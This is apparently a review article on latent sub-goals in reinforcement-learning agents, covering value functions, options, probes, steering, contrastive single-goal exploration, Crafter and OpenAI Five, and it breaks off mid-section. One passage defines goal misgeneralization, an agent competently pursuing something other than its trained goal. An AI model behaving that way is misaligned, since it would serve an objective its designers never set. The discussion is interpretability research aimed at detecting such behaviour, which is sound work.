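# Latent sub-goals in goal-conditioned policies: how agents trained for one goal come to pursue intermediate objectives

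## What counts as a latent sub-goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. A latent sub-goal is a variable inside the trained agent that encodes an intermediate objective and causes the agent to pursue it, though no input or label specifies that objective. Researchers look for these variables because trained agents often do useful things that nobody asked them to do.

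An agent in a maze is rewarded only for reaching a gem behind a locked door. After training, it walks away from the door, picks up a key in a far corner, and returns to unlock the door. What inside the agent, if anything, represents "get the key"?

Fetching the key is an intermediate objective, something the agent brings about on the way to its goal. Anyone can establish this by watching the agent. The claim that a latent sub-goal drives the fetching is about the agent's internals, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

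### Reward, value and goals

At each time step the agent perceives the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The policy is the learned function that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to a probability for each available action. In modern agents it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximise not the next reward but a discounted sum of all the rewards to come, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, write as

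V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here s is the current state, E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. V(s), the value of the state under the policy, equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows.

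Because of that last relation, value spreads backward from the gem to states that give no reward themselves, including holding the key. This explains why training would produce key-fetching, but it does not show that the agent has a sub-goal. An agent could walk to the key and back by estimating the value of each available action and always taking the highest-valued one, without any variable that means "key next".

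A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input, which may be a target state, an image or an instruction. The same network behaves differently when that input changes from "gem" to "exit". In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) define the value V(s, g, t) as the reward to expect from state s when the policy has goal g and t steps left. The agent receives a single reward when time runs out, equal to minus its distance from the goal, so a value of zero means that the policy will reach the goal. They also found that such policies do well on nearby goals and badly on distant ones, where the agent must first do something that does not look like progress, as it must when a locked door stands between it and the gem.

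### Sub-goals that designers supply

Engineers have long handled distant goals by specifying the intermediate steps by hand. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent chooses among single actions and extended courses of action, which Sutton and his co-authors call options. An option has three parts: an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start it), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

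A designer can train an option by attaching a sub-goal to it, a bonus for ending in the right place. In a small world of connected rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave an option a value of 1 for finishing in its target hallway and 0 for finishing in the other hallway or anywhere outside the room. They assumed the sub-goals were given and left open where they come from.

Nasiriany and his co-authors automated the choice of sub-goals. Their planner uses the goal-conditioned value to search for a chain of sub-goals, from the current state to the true goal, whose legs all look reachable. It then gives the first sub-goal to the policy as its goal input. Anyone can read these sub-goals off the planner's output, so they are not latent in the sense used here. In their paper, "latent" refers to the latent space the planner searches in, which is a compressed code for images.

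The maze agent has no planner and no list of options, only one network that its designers trained on one reward. If the network represents "get the key" as a separate sub-goal, it learned to do so during training, without the designers specifying it. Nobody knows in advance whether the network contains such a representation or which of its numbers encode it.

### Affordances and cues

The agent can only fetch a key it can reach and pick up. In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist Gibson coined the term "affordance" for such possibilities, defining it as what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the affordance depends on the animal as well as the surface.

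Gibson distinguished affordances from wants. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox has a "demand character", a pull that it exerts only on somebody with a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords letter-mailing, even though a passer-by's need to post a letter changes and their attention to the box may change too. A latent sub-goal is closer to Koffka's pull than to Gibson's affordance. The key affords picking up whether or not the door is locked, and the open question is what makes the agent pursue it.

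The reinforcement-learning version keeps Gibson's separation. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, start from an "intent", the distribution of next states that an action is supposed to produce. A state affords the action if the actual distribution lies within a distance ε of the intended one. A coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that ought to be going to bed, because the action would succeed, whatever its reward. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) extended intents from single actions to the whole course of an option. Nica, Khetarpal and Precup (2022), in *The Paradox of Choice*, then gave the form that suits sub-goals best. State s affords option ω for sub-goal g if

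Pr( ω reaches g before it terminates, starting from s ) > ε

Nica and colleagues use ε for a required probability, so a larger ε is stricter, whereas Khetarpal and colleagues use it for a permitted error, so a smaller one is stricter. In Nica and colleagues' example, states near a blue object afford the option of picking it up within five time steps, and distant states do not. In practice, they train a network to predict how soon the option will succeed and exclude the low predictions. The designers choose the sub-goals using their knowledge of the task.

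Under this definition, an affordance depends on the agent's skill. An agent with no competent way of grasping a key has no affordance for grasping it, even when standing next to it.

A cue is the observable feature of a scene that signals an affordance. A cue can appear without the affordance it normally signals. In Gibson's example, an adult mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. In the maze, a picture of a key painted on the wall would be such a cue.

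### Activations, probes and steering

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving an input and producing an action. A latent sub-goal, if there is one, must be some pattern in these activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one bad push. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers keeps 32 unlabeled numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board, or 2,048 per layer.

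A linear probe is a linear classifier used to find out what activations encode. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe is deliberately simple so that it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. For each square, Bush and his co-authors trained probes to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. They took the correct answers from the agent's actions in the rest of the episode. To check how much the activations add, they also trained an observation baseline, which is the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. Even with these precautions, a probe shows only that information is present. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how large language models anticipate events in a story, points out that information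 about the future may be decodable simply because it helps with the current prediction.

In steering, the experimenter goes further and changes the activations while the agent runs, in order to change what it does. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes steering a simulated walking robot, the "ant", which must visit coloured places. A controller attached to the ant's network uses internal codes, one of which amounts to "go to blue". When the experimenters switched the controller to that code, the ant headed for blue, in different contexts and whenever the switch came. But changing the activations can also impair the agent. If a steered agent stops fetching the key because it can no longer walk straight, the result is not evidence about its sub-goals.

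### Four tests and a further question

Evidence that a latent sub-goal drives an intermediate objective should pass four tests.

1. The decoding test: a probe can decode the objective from the activations better than from the observation. Where a key in view always means that the agent fetches it, the picture alone gives the answer away, and a good probe score means little.
2. The timing test: the probe can decode the objective before the behaviour begins. Suppose that one corridor leads to both the key and the door. If the probe can tell the two destinations apart only after the fork, the activations may just be registering the way the agent is walking.
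3. The steering test: changing the variable changes which objective the agent pursues and leaves its competence intact. With a red key and a blue key in the maze, the steered agent should go to the other key by a sensible route, around walls it would otherwise never have met. If it merely turns left, the variable encoded a movement.
4. The scene test: changing the scene while the goal input stays fixed switches the variable. The input remains "gem", the experimenter brings a key into view or takes it away, and the variable changes accordingly.

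Whether a sub-goal passes the decoding test depends partly on how much information the baseline is given. In the Sokoban study, the baseline improved a good deal when its input grew from one square of the board to a three-by-three patch, while the probe on the activations hardly improved from the same change. Each square's activations already contained information from elsewhere on the board. Part of the gap at a single square was therefore due to the baseline's limited input. The steering test is harder to pass by accident, and it is the only one of the four that directly tests causation.

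An agent could pass all four and still fetch keys blindly, so a further test is whether it still pursues the objective once the objective is useless. If the door is already open and the agent goes straight through to the gem, leaving the key on the floor, it has treated the key as instrumental, that is, as worth pursuing because it helps to reach something else. If it makes a detour for the key anyway, it may have a cue-bound reflex, a learned tendency to act on one kind of object when it appears, without working out whether this serves the goal.

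Training may have reinforced key-fetching because keys led to gems, and in that historical sense even the reflex is instrumental. Whether the agent now computes that a key will help it reach a gem is a separate question. A wasted detour is also not enough to establish goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, something other than the goal it was trained for. An agent that takes a pointless key and then the gem has been inefficient, but one that keeps collecting keys and ignores the gem is a much better candidate for goal misgeneralization.

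Observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to apply the four tests. The first two concern what the activations contain, and the same path through a maze is compatible with many different contents. The steering test requires changing the internal variable itself. Even the scene test, which looks the most behavioural, requires examining the agent's internal state, because an agent that maps each picture directly to a movement will also change course when a key appears, with no stored objective to switch. Behaviour does provide some evidence on the further question, though an agent that fetches a useless key may have failed to detect that the door was open.

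The Sokoban agent's behaviour looks like planning but does not prove that it plans. It belongs to a family of agents that have no explicit model of their world, yet outperform MuZero, which uses one to search ahead, and play better when given extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues allowed that many complicated learned heuristics might produce the same play, so they probed the agent's activations and then altered them.

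## How training for one goal produces intermediate behaviour

In a simple example, an agent stands in a corridor with a key three steps to its left and a gem four steps to its right, behind a locked door. The agent picks up the key by walking onto it, and the key opens the door. The only reward, 1, arrives on the step after the agent reaches the gem, and the discount rate is 0.9. The shortest successful route takes ten steps, three to the key and seven back to the gem, so the starting position has a value of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 under the best policy.

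A step to the left leaves nine steps to go and raises the value to 0.387, while a step to the right, towards the gem, leaves eleven and lowers it to 0.314. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring position with the highest value therefore walks away from the gem and fetches the key. Once the agent holds the key, the same positions have different values.

| Position | Value without the key | Value with the key |
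|---|---|---|
| One step left of the start | 0.387 | 0.590 |
| Start | 0.349 | 0.656 |
| One step right of the start | 0.314 | 0.729 |

The values rise to the left, toward the key, until the agent has the key. They then rise to the right, toward the gem, as they would from the beginning if the door were open. The agent has to detect whether it is holding the key, which it can do from the observation, but it needs no variable for "get the key". The values measure the distance to the gem along the best route, which passes through the key's position.

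This calculation assumes that the agent already has the right values, but it can only learn them by reaching the gem. Until it has done so once, every value is zero and can't guide its steps. Random steps will soon find the gem in a corridor of eight positions, but a robot arm that moves randomly will practically never grasp a peg and insert it into a narrow hole. If the arm showed useful intermediate behaviour before its first success, the backward spread of reward could not explain it.

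### Learning to reach one goal without rewards

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, reported exactly this. They gave an agent one example of the state it should reach, such as a block lying in the correct bin, and nothing else: no reward signal, no demonstrations, no measure of distance and no easier goals to practise on. The formal aim was to maximise the discounted probability of being in the goal state g,

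ρ(g) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = g) + γ Pr(s₁ = g) + γ² Pr(s₂ = g) + … ]

In a world with separate, countable states, this amounts to the corridor's reward of 1 for being at the goal. But the agent learns differently, because the method, contrastive reinforcement learning, uses every trajectory, successful or not, to learn which states tend to follow which actions.

A component called the critic scores actions using two networks. The first, φ, turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers. The second, ψ, turns a state into another list of 64 numbers. The critic's score for taking action a in state s when the goal is g is the dot product φ(s,a)·ψ(g), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score should mean that the agent is likely to reach g later if it takes the action.

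To train the critic, the algorithm draws a state and an action from its store of past trajectories, then looks a random number of steps ahead for a state f₁ that the agent actually went on to reach. It mixes f₁ with states f₂ to f_N taken from the futures of other examples, and adjusts both networks to increase

log [ exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(f₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(fⱼ)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the true future among the N candidates. A small extra term penalises extreme values of the denominator. Training moves φ(s,a) towards the representations of states that do follow and away from the others. After training, the score equals log Q(s,a,g) − log ρ(g), where Q is the discounted probability of reaching g after this action and ρ(g) is how common g is in the data overall. Since ρ(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the most likely to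 lead to the goal.

The other component, the actor, is the policy itself. It learns to choose actions that score highly, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Earlier versions of contrastive reinforcement learning gathered data by commanding a range of hand-picked goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues commanded the one hard goal in every episode. They had expected this to work badly because the critic's scores for the goal aren't based on any relevant data before the first success, and no part of the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration.

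They tried it on three tasks for a simulated robot arm and on a spiral maze, with five training runs per task. To see how hard the tasks were, they also ran a policy that chose actions uniformly at random.

| Task | Successes of the random policy | Mean trials to first success with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 75 million steps | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 75 million steps | 9,329 |
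| Reach a distant point in a spiral maze | 0 in 40 million steps | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 75 million steps | 15,895 |

The arm trained for 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes, which is far more than a few thousand trials. The single-goal agent also outperformed agents that had more help. One practised on the human-chosen range of goals, and another received a hand-designed reward for partial progress. A third used a separate high-level policy to propose sub-goals halfway to the target, and it reached the goal only in the maze, the simplest of the four tasks. In these experiments at least, an explicit mechanism for generating sub-goals was neither necessary nor sufficient.

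### Skills that appear before the first success

Liu and colleagues saved copies of the agent at regular intervals during training and watched what each copy did. In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. The agent learned these skills before it had ever completed the task. Each skill is a precondition for the next, so a teacher would have chosen the same order, but nobody had specified it.

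The researchers could not see how some other early behaviour served the goal. The agent punched the box lid, flipping it over, pushed the block far away in an arbitrary direction and knocked the peg against the box. Liu and colleagues called some of this "playful". Observers should therefore be cautious about inferring objectives from behaviour. Someone who watched only the early copies of the agent could not tell that grasping the peg would matter later and knocking it about would not.

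The agent wandered less as it became reliable. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct positions to which it had moved the object, and found that the count levelled off as the success rate rose. Later copies of the agent could recover from mistakes. If one dropped the peg, it bent down and grasped it again. The corridor agent would also pick the key up again if somebody knocked it out of its grip, because the values would again rise towards the key. Recovery may therefore not require a standing objective such as "have the peg in hand", even though it resembles the pursuit of one.

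Different training runs also produced different methods for the same task. In one run of the block task, the agent slid the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it over. In another, it lifted the block and dropped it gently. In a third, it used either method, depending on whether the block had started near the wall. The commanded goal stayed fixed while the scene determined the agent's intermediate behaviour. This is the behavioural half of the scene test, but it does not show whether an internal variable switched.

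Only one measurement of the agent's internals matched this order of skills, and it was of the critic. In the lid task, Liu and colleagues shifted one coordinate of the state at a time by 0.1 and recorded how far the critic's representation, φ(s,a), moved. Earlier in training, φ was more sensitive to the lid's position on the table. Later, it was more sensitive to the lid's height, which the agent can change only by lifting. The representation therefore came to reflect the dimension that the agent was learning to control. This result shows what the critic distinguishes, but it does not establish that a variable encodes "lift the lid" and causes the lifting.

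"Single goal" refers only to data collection. The algorithm updates the actor on many goals, sampled from states that the agent reached in earlier trajectories. When Liu and colleagues updated the actor on the hard goal alone in the block task, performance fell, which counts against the idea that the method works by fitting the policy narrowly to one goal. They also found that agents trained with single-goal data collection could reach easier goals on command, most clearly in the lid and peg tasks.

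During training, the policy was given many intermediate states as goals, although no designer selected them. The finished policy can reach at least some of those states when a person asks for them. Neither its success rate nor its order of learning can show whether it uses that ability when the command is "peg in hole", by internally setting itself the goal "hand at peg" first.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well. Their best clue was an experiment that replaced the critic's dot product with a single network that took in the state, the action and the goal together. Commanding one goal had worked better than commanding a range of goals, but with this network it worked worse. They had to cut the batch size from 256 to 32 in both arms of the comparison because of limited memory. The method's exploration seemed to depend in some way on having separate representations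 φ and ψ.

### The reward hidden in the representations

Two of the same researchers joined a follow-up that worked out a mechanism. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, start from the observation that contrastive training pulls φ(s,a) towards the representations of the states that follow. Suppose it succeeds completely, so that φ(s,a) equals the average of ψ over future states, with nearer states weighted more heavily. The score that the actor maximises can then be expanded:

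φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) · E[ ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γ ψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ² ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + … ]

Apart from the constant in front, this has the form of a value function in which the reward for being in state s is ψ(s)·ψ(g), the similarity between the agent's representations of that state and the goal. The environment gives the agent no reward, but the agent behaves as if it received more reward in states it represents as more similar to the goal, and those states can be far from the goal.

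The assumption about φ is an idealisation. Bastankhah and colleagues prove it for trajectories that never share a state. For representations spread evenly over a sphere, they prove only that φ(s,a) is proportional to the average. This is enough, because multiplying by a positive constant does not change which action ranks highest.

At the beginning of training, the representations of all states are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. Any component that all the representations share adds the same amount to every score. This amount cancels between the numerator and denominator of the contrastive loss, so the shared component doesn't help the critic tell true futures from false ones.

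Bastankhah and colleagues also rescale every representation to length 1 after each update. Suppose a representation has a shared component of 0.9. The component that distinguishes its state from others then has a length of √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. An update lengthens the distinguishing component without changing the shared one. Rescaling then shrinks both, which brings the shared component below 0.9. Repeated updates drive the shared component to zero. If the goal's representation points in the shared direction and no trajectory has reached the goal, the visited states' similarity to the goal also falls to zero.

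The actor and the critic therefore work against each other until the agent finds the goal. The actor steers the agent toward states with high goal similarity. When the agent doesn't find the goal there, the critic's training lowers the similarity of the states the agent passed through, and the actor steers it somewhere else. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this with R-MAX, a classical exploration algorithm that assumes every state has the maximum reward until experience corrects that assumption.

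A success reverses this process because the goal is now among the true future states of those on the successful path. Training therefore pulls their representations towards the goal's, making them highly similar to it from the start of the path to the end. The theory does not guarantee this along the whole path, but Bastankhah and colleagues observed it in their experiments.

The proof that similarity falls also assumes, among other things, that the goal's representation stays fixed and that all states start out alike. The rescaling is a more serious limitation, because the proof depends on it and Liu and colleagues did not rescale their representations. The theorem therefore explains a closely related algorithm rather than the exact one they used.

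The two papers also report different results for unreachable goals. Bastankhah and colleagues found that a simplified agent eventually explored its whole maze and then followed a random walk, as expected from falling similarity. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving a fair number of states unvisited. Their agent used neural networks and unscaled representations, and neither paper isolates which of these caused the different result.

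### The same behaviour without a neural network

To find out whether the mechanism depends on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues removed them. In their tabular version each state has its own vector of 16 numbers in a lookup table, and the contrastive rule updates the vectors directly. The researchers supplied the rules of movement, so the agent can tell which state each action leads to. It chooses an action with a probability that rises with the goal similarity of the resulting state s′:

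π(a | s, g) ∝ exp( ψ(s′)·ψ(g) / τ )

Here τ sets how random the choice is.

The tabular agent learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three positions, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it requires intermediate objectives, since the largest disk cannot move until the smaller ones are out of the way. Before the agent first reached the goal, it most often visited the states with the lowest goal similarity. Afterwards, it most often visited those with the highest. Both phases match the theory.

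Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the vectors with a table that stored a separate similarity number for each pair of states, and trained it with the same contrastive rule. This agent needed on the order of 100 times as much experience to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. The vectors' advantage comes from representing many states in a few dimensions, so that changing one state's representation alters its relation to all the others.

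The tabular agent is the most informative case in either paper for understanding latent sub-goals, because it shows that an agent can produce intermediate behaviour, even several steps in the right order, without a latent sub-goal. Its table is fixed after training, so only the arrangement of the disks changes from one move to the next. It has no hidden layers or memory of earlier moves, and it looks one move ahead. An observer can predict its moves by describing it as clearing the small disks to free the large one, but the agent has nowhere to store "clear the small disks" as an active objective.

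### Changing what resembles the goal

So far the evidence that goal similarity drives behaviour is a derivation and correlations. Bastankhah and colleagues also tested this by intervening, in mazes where the agent moves continuously and the critic is a neural network. In a four-room maze, they fixed the representations of a patch in the top-right room to match the goal's. The agent visited that room far more often than an unmodified agent did, and it often detoured through the patch even in episodes when it reached the true goal.

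They then set the representations of an entire room to the negative of the goal's. The agent avoided the room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. In another experiment, they left the representations unchanged and moved the agent's starting position close to the goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region whose representations were highly similar to the goal's, even where a shorter path led straight to the goal.

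These results support a causal interpretation in mazes, but the evidence for the robot arm is only observational. On the block task, the hand moved towards regions of high similarity, their similarity then fell, and the hand moved on to others.

In the corridor, this mechanism could lead an agent to start fetching the key before it had ever reached the gem. After enough failures, the positions it can visit without the key would have lost their similarity to the goal. The agent would have visited almost none of the same positions with the key, so these might still resemble the goal. At first, it would fetch the key because holding it leads to states that training has not yet ruled out. After a success, it would fetch the key because holding it leads to the gem. A useless object could attract the agent for the same initial reason, which would explain punched lids and scattered blocks.

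The single-goal agent is drawn to only some unfamiliar states, however. Bastankhah and colleagues added a dimension to the four-room maze that the agent could move along freely but that had no bearing on the goal. The single-goal agent covered 40 per cent of the enlarged maze, while a comparison agent with an explicit bonus for novelty covered 65 per cent. In the original maze, the single-goal agent had covered more, 90 per cent against 82. Bastankhah and colleagues conjecture that the neural network generalises, so that ruling out one state also lowers the similarity of its unvisited neighbours.

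Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, applied contrastive learning to teams of agents. On one simulated battle task, they added several kinds of randomness to a standard team-learning method, and it never succeeded. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the exploration, but Eysenbach co-wrote this paper and the other two, so it is not independent confirmation.

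The more recent *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) points out that all earlier contrastive methods learn from data collected by older versions of the policy, and adapts the approach to learn from the current policy's data. Bastankhah and colleagues argue that contrast with newly visited rooms helps to push the older rooms in the store away from the goal. Agents that keep no such store would show how much the intermediate behaviour depends on that contrast.

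### Whether goal similarity is itself a sub-goal

Bastankhah and colleagues describe the changing pattern of similarity as a curriculum of sub-goals, and the patch experiment gives some support to this description. Changing the patch, an internal quantity that was not named in the agent's input, made a competent agent go somewhere new.

The intervention changed how the agent rates a place, as raising the value of one position in the corridor would. The agent has such a rating for every state, and these ratings stay the same throughout an episode. A latent sub-goal would change within the episode, for example when the agent picked up the key and turned to the door. Steering the sub-goal would redirect the agent without changing its ratings. The patch experiment does not distinguish between a change in ratings and a change in sub-goal, and the tabular agent has only ratings.

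The neural agents might represent sub-goals as well as ratings. The policy network in the robot experiments had two hidden layers of 256 units each, and training on many goals had taught it to pursue intermediate states when they were given as goals. When its goal is to put the peg in the hole, such a network could form an internal representation of grasping the peg and act on it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bastankhah and colleagues trained a probe on the policy's hidden layers, so their experiments don't show whether it does.

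## Reading the next objective from hidden activations

Researchers train probes on a policy's hidden layers to find out whether they encode sub-goals such as "grasp the peg" or "get the key". A probe for a future objective is harder to build than a probe for something in the current scene, because the correct label depends on what the agent does later. The experimenter has to let the agent continue, then use its later behavior to label the earlier activations.

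### Building the probe

Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, provides a worked example. The agent sees a small image of its immediate surroundings and inventory. It can unlock 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. For instance, it needs wood and a nearby table to make a wood pickaxe. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) trained agents on Crafter with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm with no planning component. They then probed the agents' activations to test whether they revealed the next achievement. This kind of probing takes five steps.

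1. Choose the candidate objectives. They should be events that a program can detect in a recording, such as the 22 achievements. The probe can only find objectives on this list, so it will miss any that the agent has carved up differently.
2. Run an agent and record the activations at each step. Moon and colleagues collected 215,578 game states and used the 1,024 activations from which the network computes its action.
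3. Label each moment with what happened next. If the agent collects wood at step 40 and places a table at step 65, every step from 41 to 65 gets the label "place table".
4. Train the probe on some episodes and test it on others. Neighbouring frames look almost the same and usually share a label, so a probe that has seen frame 50 can get frame 51 right by recognising a near copy.
5. Compare the score with the observation baseline, and with the same probe trained on the activations of an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights.

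The fourth step sometimes needs a stricter split. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language-model agent will fail at its task. It kept all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split, since a probe could otherwise learn which tasks are hard. It also included a baseline given only how far the attempt had progressed. A probe for objectives needs a similar baseline, because some achievements in Crafter tend to come early in an episode, so progress alone could help predict the next objective.

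Moon and colleagues' probe predicted the next achievement correctly 44.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for guessing evenly among the 22 options. Its confidence was usually low, with a median probability of 0.24 for the correct answer. The labels came from the play of a different and stronger agent, so the score shows that the PPO agent's activations help to predict what a good player would do next, which may differ from what the PPO agent itself was about to do. Moon and colleagues reported no observation baseline and did not say whether their training and test states came from separate episodes. The agent also earned a reward of 1 the first time it unlocked each achievement, so the designers had specified these objectives.

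They then added a training phase that pulled the activations for each moment towards those for the next achievement. The probe's accuracy rose to 73.6 per cent, which is unsurprising because the extra training aimed at that. The agent's overall score in the game also rose, from 15.6 to 21.8. This suggests that information about the next achievement is useful to the agent, although part of the gain came from other additions, including a memory of the last achievement.

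### How a good score can mislead

The label may be obvious from the scene. For example, an agent standing beside a table with wood in its inventory is quite likely to make a pickaxe next. The observation baseline, which Bush and colleagues used with their Sokoban agent, is meant to detect such cases.

For images, however, a linear probe on the raw input is a weak baseline. It can only compute a weighted sum of pixels, which is a poor way to recognise a tree, so a probe on almost any network that has learned to recognise objects will beat it. A probe on an untrained network is a somewhat stronger baseline because that network also transforms the image nonlinearly. If a probe on the trained network still does better, training has added something, but that may just be better object recognition. A more demanding baseline would give the probe a list of the visible objects, their positions and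 the inventory.

A probe trained on activations can do worse than a baseline that doesn't use them. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could decode an intermediate target from the activations of a language model that had to choose between two actions. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's eventual choice scored 0.195. A follow-up found that the probe's setup had made it insensitive to the labels, so the low score did not prove that the model lacked the information.

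The probe may also infer the next objective itself. Suppose the maze agent's activations encode the positions of the agent, the key and the door, and whether the door is locked, but not what to do next. A probe with hidden layers could combine these facts into "key next" and score well. This is why researchers use linear probes. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no such information. Experimenters can check for this by retraining the probe on shuffled labels; if it still scores well, it is memorising.

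Finally, the policy may not use the information that a probe finds. One check, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes in its account of earlier work, is to delete that information and see whether behaviour changes. Researchers who did this found that how well a probe could read a property need not match how much the property mattered to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects: replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

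### OpenAI Five

An early attempt to read objectives from activations involved a much larger agent, OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, usually after destroying several of the towers that guard it. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time.

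A recurrent network with no planner or list of sub-goals controlled each hero, carrying a memory of 4,096 numbers from one decision to the next. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, reasoned that if the agent planned minutes ahead, this memory was one of the few places where it could keep the plan. They trained decoders, small networks with hidden layers, to use the memory to predict future events, including the hero helping to destroy a particular enemy building, the hero reaching a region of the map, and the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings.

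Instead of naming the next event, their labels recorded how soon an event would come:

y_t = max( γ · y_{t+1}, x_t )

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before a tower falls and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. At 7.5 steps per second, it is 0.78 at 30 seconds before the fall, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. Taking the maximum means only the nearest event counts. For rewards such as gold, where the total matters, Raiman and colleagues used a sum instead.

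The rule also let the decoder learn about events that happened after a training slice ended. The training system cut games into slices of 34 seconds and learned from each slice while the game was still going on, so a slice could not show whether a tower fell a minute later. Raiman and colleagues therefore took the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice and discounted it backwards. If the decoder predicted 0.70 at the end, the moment ten seconds earlier got the label 0.70 × γ⁷⁵, or 0.64. Over many slices, information about fallen towers spread back to earlier moments, much as value spreads backwards from the gem in the maze.

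Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the decoders for buildings did not shape the agent, because training them did not update the main network. They also warn against reading the predictions as plain probabilities, because 0.47 could mean that an event is certain to happen in a minute and a half or that a less likely event is closer.

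Raiman and colleagues chose the threshold for a positive prediction using 4,000 games that the agent played against itself, then tested the decoders on another 1,000. The decoders correctly predicted objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and networks from later in training allowed earlier predictions. In the first game against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they stopped predicting a continued attack on a tower when an enemy hero came to defend it.

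Raiman and colleagues took these results as evidence of planning, but destroying towers was itself rewarded. Berner and colleagues report a reward of between 2.25 and 4.5 for a tower and 5 for winning the game. An agent that estimates its future reward has to anticipate falling towers, so finding them in its memory is weaker evidence of a latent sub-goal than finding a key that gave no reward. A better subject for the decoders would have been the agent from Berner and colleagues' small-scale experiment, which trained without the partial rewards and still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently.

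The decoders were non-linear, and Raiman and colleagues reported no baseline that used only the observations. Each hero received about 16,000 values describing the game at every step, and a network with hidden layers might predict many attacks from those alone. The improvement over training shows that something in the memory changed, though this could be a better representation of the current situation. The 30 to 90 seconds are also measured back from the event itself, such as the fall of a tower. The heroes may already have been marching towards the tower when the decoder predicted its fall, so these figures do not satisfy the timing test.

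The decoders for enemy objectives, which predicted the loss of the team's own buildings, raise a further doubt. Their predictions kept improving until the end of training. The agent presumably did not aim to lose its buildings, so the memory must have supported forecasts of events that no agent on that team had as a sub-goal. Forecasting may also explain the successful predictions about enemy towers. Telling a forecast from an objective would have required changing the memory and checking whether the team attacked a different tower, which Raiman and colleagues did not do.

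### When reward teaches the stage of a task

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses tasks small enough that we know in advance what the agent's memory should contain, which nobody could specify for OpenAI Five. Each task is a finite automaton, a set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment draws it at random on the rest. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and its only reward is 1 if the episode ends in an accepted state. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the episode must end on even.

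The hidden state is the stage the task has reached. Decoding it does not reveal an objective, because the stage is a fact about the past. But an agent needs to keep track of the stage somehow if its next objective depends on it, as "get the key" depends on not having the key yet.

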